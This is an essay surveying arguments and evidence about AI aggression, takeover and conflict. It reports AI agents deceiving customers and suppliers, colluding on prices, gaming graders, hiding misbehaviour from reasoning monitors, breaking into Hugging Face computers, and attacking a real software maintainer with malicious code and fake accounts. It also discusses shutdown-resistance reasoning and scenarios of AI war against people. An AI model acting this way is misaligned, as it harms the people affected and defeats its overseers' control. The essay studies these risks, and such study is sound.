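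Andon Labs later extended the simulation to a full year and added an Arena in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any earlier model, partly by dishonest means. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and persuaded its competitors in the Arena to fix prices. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so it is hard to tell how much of the misconduct came from the instructions rather than the model.

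*AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of online shops, a supermarket, and up to four stores that share a warehouse. An agent's score depends mainly on how much money it makes. If developers used such scores to choose between models, a lie that saved $20 would count as skill, just as unobserved rule-breaking does in the Price equation example. Testers could fix this fairly easily by deducting the cost of every broken promise and illegal agreement, if they could find them all.

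### Making restraint pay

Hendrycks proposes several remedies because he expects each to fail sometimes. One is to train an AI system to weigh several moral views, as if their supporters sat in a parliament. A view that people thought 40% likely to be right would get 40% of the seats. Another is an artificial conscience, a separate program that checks each action an agent is considering and blocks the unacceptable ones. Researchers would also develop ways to inspect models' inner workings for signs of deception.

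A company that installed a conscience in its agents might lose business to one that did not. Hendrycks therefore wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, so that every competitor faces the same limits. He also wants countries to cooperate so that they don't undercut each other. He advises against granting AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder to withdraw harmful systems. That advice could be unjust if some systems can suffer, and he recommends not building such systems.

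People could also reward good behaviour directly. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to find when this would be enough. Copies of an AI system share software and computers, so one fault can disable many at once, and people then choose which systems to restore. Helping people takes resources that a system could have used to copy itself, but a helpful system recovers better if people favour it after a failure.

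For example, suppose a helpful system grows 1.6-fold in a normal year and a self-interested one doubles, but in two years of every ten a failure prevents both from growing. If people restore all of the helpful system's copies after each failure but only a tenth of the other's, the helpful system grows about 43-fold over the decade and the self-interested one about 2.6-fold. If the self-interested system learned to restore half of its own copies, it would grow 64-fold and overtake the helpful one. Rewarding helpful systems by restoring them therefore works only as long as systems need people to recover from failures.

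People must also be able to tell which systems have helped them. Lo and Zhao point out that checking this takes effort while everyone shares the benefits, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may be too little to stop the human population from declining.

Tougher penalties don't always help either, because when inspectors make mistakes, a very heavy penalty can make hiding misconduct more attractive than stopping it. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it. Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 OpenAI test of roughly 1,200 agents. The agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking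 into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would be very hard because many people already have copies of freely downloadable models. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) suggest a more practical first step, which is to test whether an AI system and the tools around it can evolve. Regulators would then know when to impose stricter controls.

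Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves, despite his doubts about the rest of the argument. If some escaped anyway, he thinks people would need docile AI systems to hunt them down. Hendrycks similarly proposes a coalition of AI systems and people, which he calls a Leviathan, to stop any one system from seizing power. He warns that it would fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, or if its AI members colluded against people. Collusion is a practical worry because the agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without anyone asking them to.

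## Aggression as a means to a goal

Competition could make AI systems more aggressive over many generations, but a single system might also harm people simply because doing so helped it finish a task. Researchers argued about this possibility long before any machine was capable of it, and since July 2026 they have had real incidents to study.

### Why machines might have no urge to dominate

The best-known argument that AI systems will not seek dominance is *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our primate ancestors. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence evolved to help them survive. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so in their view these systems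 have no such instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other clever animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans live mostly alone, and their fights are usually between males competing for females. They conclude that the pursuit of dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly complained in 2015 that stories of AI takeover project an alpha male's psychology onto the idea of intelligence. He thought it telling that few technologists imagined AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

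These arguments work well against the claim that a machine will want power because it is intelligent. They are weaker for today's language models than for the systems of 2019, because language models learn from the writing of humans, who did evolve, and that writing is full of ambition and fear of death. LeCun and Zador also consider only a desire for dominance for its own sake. A system without that desire could still act aggressively as a means to another goal, just as a burglar breaks a window to get into a house.

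### Survival and power as useful steps

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and prevent changes to its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), agrees with LeCun that intelligence can serve almost any goal. But a system that aims to cure malaria and one that aims to count grains of sand would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off.

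Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 point for delivering a cup and nothing otherwise, and there is a probability *p* that a person will switch it off on the way. The robot can press a button that disables this person. Its expected score is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. A robot that maximises its expected score will press the button as long as *p* is above zero, even though it feels no hatred and has no survival instinct.

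Deducting points for pressing the button can stop the robot from pressing it, but it doesn't deter the robot from other ways of avoiding being switched off. With a deduction of *c*, the robot presses only if *c* is less than *p*, so a deduction of 0.05 is enough when the person has a 1% chance of switching it off. If the robot could also lock the person in a cupboard, and nobody had thought to deduct points for that, it would do that instead.

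Russell prefers to make the robot unsure of what people want. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), he and colleagues at Berkeley considered a robot that can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of gaining the person 10 points and a 40% chance of losing them 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, a person who knows which case applies will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot therefore gains by leaving the off switch alone. The gain shrinks if the person often makes mistakes, and it disappears once the robot is certain of what the person wants.

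In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), Hinton argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He had also said of AI systems that "they want to survive like we do", based on a story about a chatbot instructed to pursue its goal at all costs. The story is poor evidence that AI systems have this inclination themselves, because the chatbot's ruthlessness came from its instructions.

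Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* rejects the whole argument as a false analogy with living things. On this view, a properly designed system has conditional goals that people control from outside, so it need not resist being switched off. Such a system is possible, and Russell's waiting robot is an example. But developers train a language model and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing its goals directly.

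### The 2019 exchange

When LeCun shared the Scientific American article on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds objected that LeCun had never addressed instrumental goals. Olds gave the example of a system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would resist shutdown because it could earn nothing while switched off. Russell added the example of the coffee robot, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, asked LeCun to respond.

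LeCun gave five answers. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to survive, and people can switch it off. Only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. A competent designer would also make it possible to add safeguards later. Machines are physically vulnerable, and an attacker can destroy one without being clever, just as a virus can kill a person. Finally, a machine built only to stop a rogue machine would beat it if both had the same computing power, because specialists beat generalists.

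Zador added that killing people is a risky way to get coffee, since they might retaliate, and that an all-powerful robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that disabling the person was the best solution to the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. A force field is milder than killing, but it still stops people from switching the robot off.

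LeCun then compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes, which would be deadly but nobody would be stupid enough to build. He also doubted that instrumental goals are strong, since orangutans are intelligent and seldom try to dominate one another. Orangutans are weaker evidence than he thought, because an animal that lives alone and eats fruit has few plans that others of its kind could obstruct, while people could often get in the way of a machine with a large project.

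The computer scientist Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build a machine whose goals conflicted with human values. Russell answered that companies do it all the time, for example with social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because Facebook had given the wrong goal to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun replied that laws and companies normally work this way, because nobody can foresee every effect of a rule and people correct it when problems appear.

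Bengio tried to identify what they really disagreed about. He accepted that people have more control over a machine's goals than over one another's, but argued that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a badly written goal and do more damage, which leaves less time to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. LeCun thought they perhaps disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a very powerful system with a bad goal that they could not change.

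Russell's argument was stronger on this last point. LeCun's plan relies on correcting a machine after it misbehaves, and the coffee robot shows why a machine might prevent the correction. LeCun was more convincing when he said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their tasks without regard to the goal. That was a good reason not to panic in 2019, but AI agents now pursue goals for days at a time.

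### Byrnes's argument from impressive feats

Russell's robot is ruthless because he defined it that way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tries to show that real superintelligent systems would be ruthless too, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. By this he means that they would lie, cheat and steal whenever it paid, and would not care whether anyone lived or died. His argument has five steps:

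1. A machine that can run innovative companies for years or invent new sciences isn't acting at random, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the machine searches for whatever brings about a desired outcome, or it copies what skilled people would do.
3. Searching is ruthless by default. Copying is not, because the people whom the machine copies are not ruthless.
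4. Superintelligence has to go far beyond what people already know, and copying can't do that.
5. So superintelligence will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes calls a system that searches in this way consequentialist. He says such a search turns harmless-sounding goals into alarming ones. "It is good if the person is happy" becomes a drive to make the person's happiness as probable as possible, which the system could do by drugging them. "It is bad to lie" becomes "it is bad to get caught lying". He adds that people who built such systems before language models became dominant know from experience that the systems exploit whatever their designers left out.

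How dangerous this is depends on the options a system can consider. Byrnes is happy for ruthless programs to play chess and design chips. But an agent with a bank account and internet access has far more options, and some of them will involve harming people.

People are a counterexample, since they search for ways to get what they want and most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to their evolved social instincts, and says that nobody yet knows how to give machines an equivalent. His conclusion assumes that nobody will solve this problem, so a breakthrough could make it false.

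The fourth step is based on human history. People invented language, science and a world economy without anyone to copy, using much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make similar progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. He thinks they would have to keep whatever achieved results, and that over the centuries this would dilute everything they had learned from people.

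Human influence could fade quickly. If each round of learning preserved 99% of it, about 37% would remain after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500. But developers could keep adding human examples. The measure of success also matters. A system that learns from whatever passes a proof checker gets better at mathematics and gains nothing by mistreating anyone, while one that learns from whatever makes the most money might learn to cheat its customers.

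A commenter on the essay asked why a model trained on human text, and then by reinforcement, could not keep human restraint while it learned to search. The commenter argued that people in the box would also learn what works by trial and error, but their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people should behave similarly. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new subject, but not the learning in between, at least for subjects missing from their training data. The commenter thought a restrained system was probably possible, but expected developers to make a ruthless one by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

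That objection has become more important since Byrnes wrote. He argued that language models owe nearly all their abilities to imitation, and that as long as they do, they will never get far beyond human data. Eight months later, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), AI drove a surge of advances in mathematics that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought surpassed those of the previous decade. The new results were not in the models' training texts, so either imitation can take models further than Byrnes thought or reinforcement learning already contributes a good deal. If reinforcement learning is responsible, Byrnes's argument implies that models should be getting more ruthless, which testers can check.

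### Winning points without finishing the race

Specification gaming, or reward hacking, means satisfying the wording of a goal without doing what its designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

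The crashes harmed nobody, so the program was not aggressive. Specification gaming becomes aggressive when the easiest way to score involves deceiving or overriding a person.

A model has more to gain from cheating when a task is hard. Suppose a grader awards 1 point for any result that looks correct, and a model can honestly solve a task 30% of the time. Honest work earns more points on average only if the grader catches more than 70% of fakes. If the model could solve the task 95% of the time, the grader would need to catch just over 5%. Deducting a point for each detected fake lowers the 70% threshold to 35%. But undetected fakes still earn a point, so training may also make fakes more convincing.

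Current models differ widely in how often they cheat, as the security company Gray Swan found in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This range suggests that developers can do a lot to prevent cheating. Even at the lowest rate, though, an agent with 1,000 opportunities to cheat each day would do so about eight times a day.

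### Mythos 5 and the software project

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was testing whether AI agents could solve a hard cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

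Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The conditions were unusual because the institute had left internet access open and switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, but Mythos 5 misbehaved even when the instructions were correct.

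The institute, a government body that specialises in AI safety, had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because the instruction seemed unnecessary for models with safety training. That reasoning seemed sensible at the time, which counts against LeCun's view that only a foolish designer would omit a safeguard.

The model's plan included deceiving the maintainer, although it could have reported that it was stuck instead. Its conduct was therefore aggressive if it believed the maintainer was a real person. In its written reasoning, however, it described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise.

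Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether that mistaken belief explained the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered with about four additions that an attack would do harm and was outside the rules, but it still attacked in every run, even with all 16.

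When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Both sides of the 2019 debate could cite this result. The prohibition cut the attack rate from 100% to 12%, so LeCun was right that adding a safeguard can work well. But 12% is a very high rate for an attack that the notes explicitly prohibited, and designers can't prohibit actions they don't foresee.

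Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the same convenient conclusion. They call this a form of motivated reasoning and think it was aimed at completing the task. People also find poor arguments for what they already want to do, so the model may have learned the habit from human writing.

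Anthropic described a similar fault in separate incidents as recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Neither investigation found an urge to dominate anyone. The conduct looks more like that of Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee, than that of Pinker's alpha male, who seeks dominance.

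### Whether newer models are better

Aggressive behaviour in one model might be an accident of its training. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cybersecurity challenge with a permitted target, and notes on its failed attempts so far. The table gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

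| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the rules |
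| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with ability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later models. GPT-5.5's lack of attacks is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back mainly for practical reasons might attack once it became more capable.

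The improvement in Anthropic's models may not be real. Mythos 5's output mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer models' output mentioned this much more often, and a model that suspects such a test generally doesn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. To find out, testers would need scenarios that the models can't distinguish from real work, or records of how the models behave in ordinary use.

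By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack real people. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included the claim that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nothing in the scenario was real. The attacks still broke the rules of the task.

Nobody gave the same scenarios to human security testers. Professionals would know that attacking a stranger's project is a crime, so they would presumably almost never do it. Mythos 5 was therefore probably far more aggressive than the people who would otherwise do this work. It is unclear whether the newest models are too.

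OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September because its researchers had safety concerns, including about unauthorised behaviour, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, then had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. This roughly matches the cycle of mistake and correction that LeCun predicted, but one good result on a cheating test can't show that the cycle will keep working as models become more capable.

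### Christiano's warning

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", BetaKit reports.

Christiano argues that developers want models that help people, but training can reward only what a grader measures. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises his view that current methods therefore produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, Christiano would put the chance of a takeover at about one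 in two.

Unlike Byrnes, Christiano bases his warning on existing models. He compares a takeover to the Hugging Face break-in, during which OpenAI's agents also took control of the computers running their own evaluation. He thinks those agents followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that they did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim for a complete takeover.

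Those are large differences. An agent that tampers with its grader does so to get a better score, which doesn't require governing anybody. Mythos 5 did treat a person as an obstacle, but it sought one piece of data and showed no sign of pursuing anything more. Christiano's estimate therefore depends on ambition growing along with ability, and there is much less evidence for that than for cheating.

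Christiano doesn't think the problem is hopeless. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution.

A system may need more ambition for longer tasks. LeCun's first answer to Russell was that a robot has no reason to resist the off switch once it has delivered the coffee. That is reassuring for an agent whose job takes five minutes, but an agent told to make a company as profitable as possible for ten years would have a reason to resist for the whole decade, and money and allies would help it throughout.

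## Why people and machines might fight, and why states with machines might

An AI system whose goals conflict with people's could fight them or offer them a deal. War destroys things that both sides want, which is why rival governments settle most of their disputes without fighting. Anyone who predicts that capable machines will attack people therefore has to explain what would stop the two sides from reaching a deal that left both better off than war would. The same applies to anyone who predicts that rival states will fight each other with machines that obey them.

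### The bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible governments ever fight, given that war is costly whoever wins. Suppose that two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory or the use of the world's computers. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*. A can then expect *p* − *c* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *d*. Both prefer a deal to war if A's share, *x*, satisfies

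*p* − *c* < *x* < *p* + *d*

For example, if A has a 60% chance of winning and war would destroy 0.1 of value for each side, A can expect 0.5 from fighting and B can expect 0.3. Both do better with any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. The range is 0.2 wide because that is the total value war would destroy.

The two sides don't have to like each other for this to work. The model assumes that they want opposite things, that neither enjoys gambling, and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they nearly always can, since one side can pay the other or give way on a different issue. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

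Fearon finds two convincing reasons why such sides might still fight. They may disagree about who would win and be unable to settle the disagreement by talking, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

### Disagreement about strength

Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 85%, while B still puts it at 60%. A now demands at least 0.75 and B offers at most 0.7, so no deal is possible. This happens whenever A's estimate exceeds B's by more than the total cost of the war.

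The two sides could try to compare evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and revealing the truth can destroy an advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack.

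In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that people and AI systems would be especially likely to misjudge each other. He considers systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with those of people. Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's test score into its chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between people and AI systems to learn from. People can't read a system's plans from its inner workings, and systems often behave unexpectedly in new situations.

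These reasons show that the outcome would be uncertain, but war requires the two sides to disagree about it, and they could be equally unsure. Goldstein therefore adds that machines may analyse evidence differently from people, and that people may be overconfident because they think of machines as servants that could never rebel. Overconfidence seems the more likely source of disagreement, since most forecasters have underestimated AI so far.

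The weaker side can start such a war. Suppose that people think the machines have a 5% chance of winning, the machines think they have a 30% chance, and each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting. The machines demand at least 0.2 and people offer at most 0.15, so they fight, although both sides expect people to win.

Better tests would help, as Goldstein suggests, but even the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network had no defenders. A machine trying to prove its strength by revealing a weakness in an enemy's network would also be in Japan's position, because the enemy would then repair the weakness.

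### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that agree about their relative strength may still fight if it is changing. Suppose that A has a 60% chance of winning now but will have a 90% chance once it finishes a new weapon. A will then accept nothing below 0.8, which leaves B at most 0.2. War now is worth 0.3 to B, so B attacks before the weapon is finished. A would gladly promise to settle for 0.6, but once it is strong it will have a reason to break the promise, and nobody can make it keep its word. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. He points out that B has a reason to attack now even if it doesn't fear a later attack, because the peace it would have to accept later is bad enough.

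A could try to pay B in advance. Suppose the prize is a yearly income, and both sides value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth ten times the first year's income. War costs each side one year's income. Fighting now is worth 3 times the first year's income to B. If A gives up the entire first year's income, B gets 1 from that and at most 1.8 from its share of later income. The total is at most 2.8, so B still does better by attacking.

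If A's chance rose by only five percentage points a year for six years, they could avoid war. A could keep B from attacking by giving it 75% of the income in the first year, 70% in the second, and so on down to 50% in the sixth. After that, A could take everything, because B would have nothing to gain from a war. This fits Powell's (2006) finding that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down. It also shows that a slow shift can leave the weaker side with nothing, even without a war. If machines gained strength slowly, people might have no good moment to fight and still lose what they had.

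Goldstein expects machines to gain strength quickly because more data and computing power make AI systems more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and systems may learn to improve themselves. People would then be losing strength relative to machines, and they might attack first by shutting down data centres. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Machines that foresaw such an attack would have a reason to act before people did.

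How much this matters depends on the speed of progress, which was still steady by Google DeepMind's own measure in October 2026. But a single AI system can be losing power even when AI as a whole is gaining it. A system that expects its developer to replace it within months has less to lose by acting now than by waiting.

Some deals would themselves change the balance of power between people and an AI system. The system would become weaker if it let people install an off switch, and stronger if people let it improve itself. Either side would then have less reason to keep to the original terms. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage.

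The advantage of striking first can also rule out a deal. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a shoot-out but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the original example, suppose A's chance of winning is 75% if it attacks first and 45% if B does. A then needs at least 0.65 of the prize to keep the peace and B needs at least 0.45, which add up to more than the whole prize.

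A sudden cyberattack could give the side that strikes first an advantage. Fearon doubts that such an advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage mostly leaves less room for a deal, which makes other problems more dangerous.

### Keeping a war limited

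If war did break out, both sides might still want to limit it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side then benefits from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human armies often manage this by respecting obvious lines, such as a coast, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side knows that bombing the other's cities puts its own at risk. Goldstein fears that machines would have no civilians or cities of their own to lose, and that their data centres might stand in the middle of human cities.

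The difference may be smaller than Goldstein suggests, since machines would need data centres and power stations, which are large, fixed and easy to damage. He mentions a proposal to match each human city with a computing cluster, so that both sides know what they would lose by attacking. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. That would create a clear border, but a continent of data centres outside human control would also make the machines stronger, which is one of his reasons for expecting war.

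### Trade and legal rights

Some writers think AI systems would have better ways than war to get what they want. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* expects systems that don't share human goals to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their work for property, which would also benefit people because trade creates wealth. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* adds that economists already model people as having entirely different goals from one another, and that these models do not generally predict war.

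Under current law, an AI system can't own anything or make a binding agreement, and its owner may delete it at any time. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this pushes both people and AI systems towards violence. They illustrate the problem with invented payoffs.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for people |
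| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for people | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would reliably keep the peace, because people would lose whatever the AI gained and so be tempted to take the right away. The right also works only with certain payoffs. An AI that people exploit must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and people must get more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so the two payoffs must total more than 4,000.

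They would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. A contract never to attack would be useless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 points to each side, after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 points they could have gained by attacking.

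This calculation counts a trade in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that valuing later trades less would generally just require more trades. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000 points, and a successful attack is still better. Trade can therefore keep the peace only if both sides expect it to remain frequent and valuable for a long time.

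They also need to trust each other, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 10,000 points, a side should trade when it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that the other will too. If trade is worth only 6,000 points, that chance must be more than one in two. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would provide some of this trust by showing that people intend to cooperate.

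Evidence from human conflicts gives Salib and Goldstein some support. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and governments sometimes destroy trade that benefits them. Salib and Goldstein themselves cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized merchants' assets and drove away much of the country's business.

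Rights would also let AI systems earn money, which they could spend on weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights on condition that the systems don't use their wealth to become more dangerous. They would withhold the rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves unsupervised and to have full privacy. Those limits would be hard to enforce against a system that could rent computers through human partners. Hendrycks worries that rights would protect harmful systems, which is less of a concern if such systems are easy to identify, because a court could then revoke their rights.

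### When the stronger side need not bargain

The bargaining model predicts a deal, but the deal may be bad for the weaker side. Suppose machines have a 99.9% chance of defeating people and would lose 0.1% of the prize by fighting. They will then accept no less than 99.8% of the prize, which leaves people with at most 0.2%. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would need around 4% of the world's land. A deal the machines would accept could therefore leave most people with nowhere to live.

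People could get better terms from machines by threatening to destroy what the machines wanted, much as retreating armies burn crops. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to ignore this threat, since it would need to win with few losses and before people could do much damage. However, an AI might accept large losses if it stood to gain far more. A system that hoped to use the resources of the whole solar system might regard the loss of every factory on earth as a short delay.

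Trade also fails at the same extreme, because comparative advantage can make human work useful to much more capable machines only while computing power is scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI with unlimited computing power would have no need to trade. Goldstein leaves far stronger systems out of his paper because they would not bargain with people, just as people do not bargain with ants. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that the classic arguments for AI takeover mostly assume that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. If that assumption is wrong, a system would face a much harder choice about whether to try.

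Barnett's case for trade is therefore most convincing while people and machines are fairly evenly matched, which is also when the causes of war Goldstein describes matter most. The case for trade weakens as machines become stronger than people, unless some machines side with people. Goldstein's argument could hold even if some do, because it requires only that one system, or a group that can act together, become strong enough to challenge a state.

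### Cheaper losses and less fear

States could fight each other over AI even if every machine obeyed its owner. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that rapid AI development could increase the risk of nuclear war through the two problems Fearon identified. A government might hide how good its military AI was, and its rival might misjudge the outcome of a war as a result. A government that expected a rival's AI to make its nuclear weapons useless might also attack while the weapons still worked.

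Strategists have also suggested that machines will make states more likely to escalate conflicts. One reason is that losing a machine harms a state less than losing a crew. In the hawk-dove game, constant fighting can become the best strategy when injuries are less harmful, but the animals in that game can't negotiate. States can, so less harmful losses only narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. The table shows the effect when A has a 60% chance of winning.

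| Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Disagreement about A's chance that rules out a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
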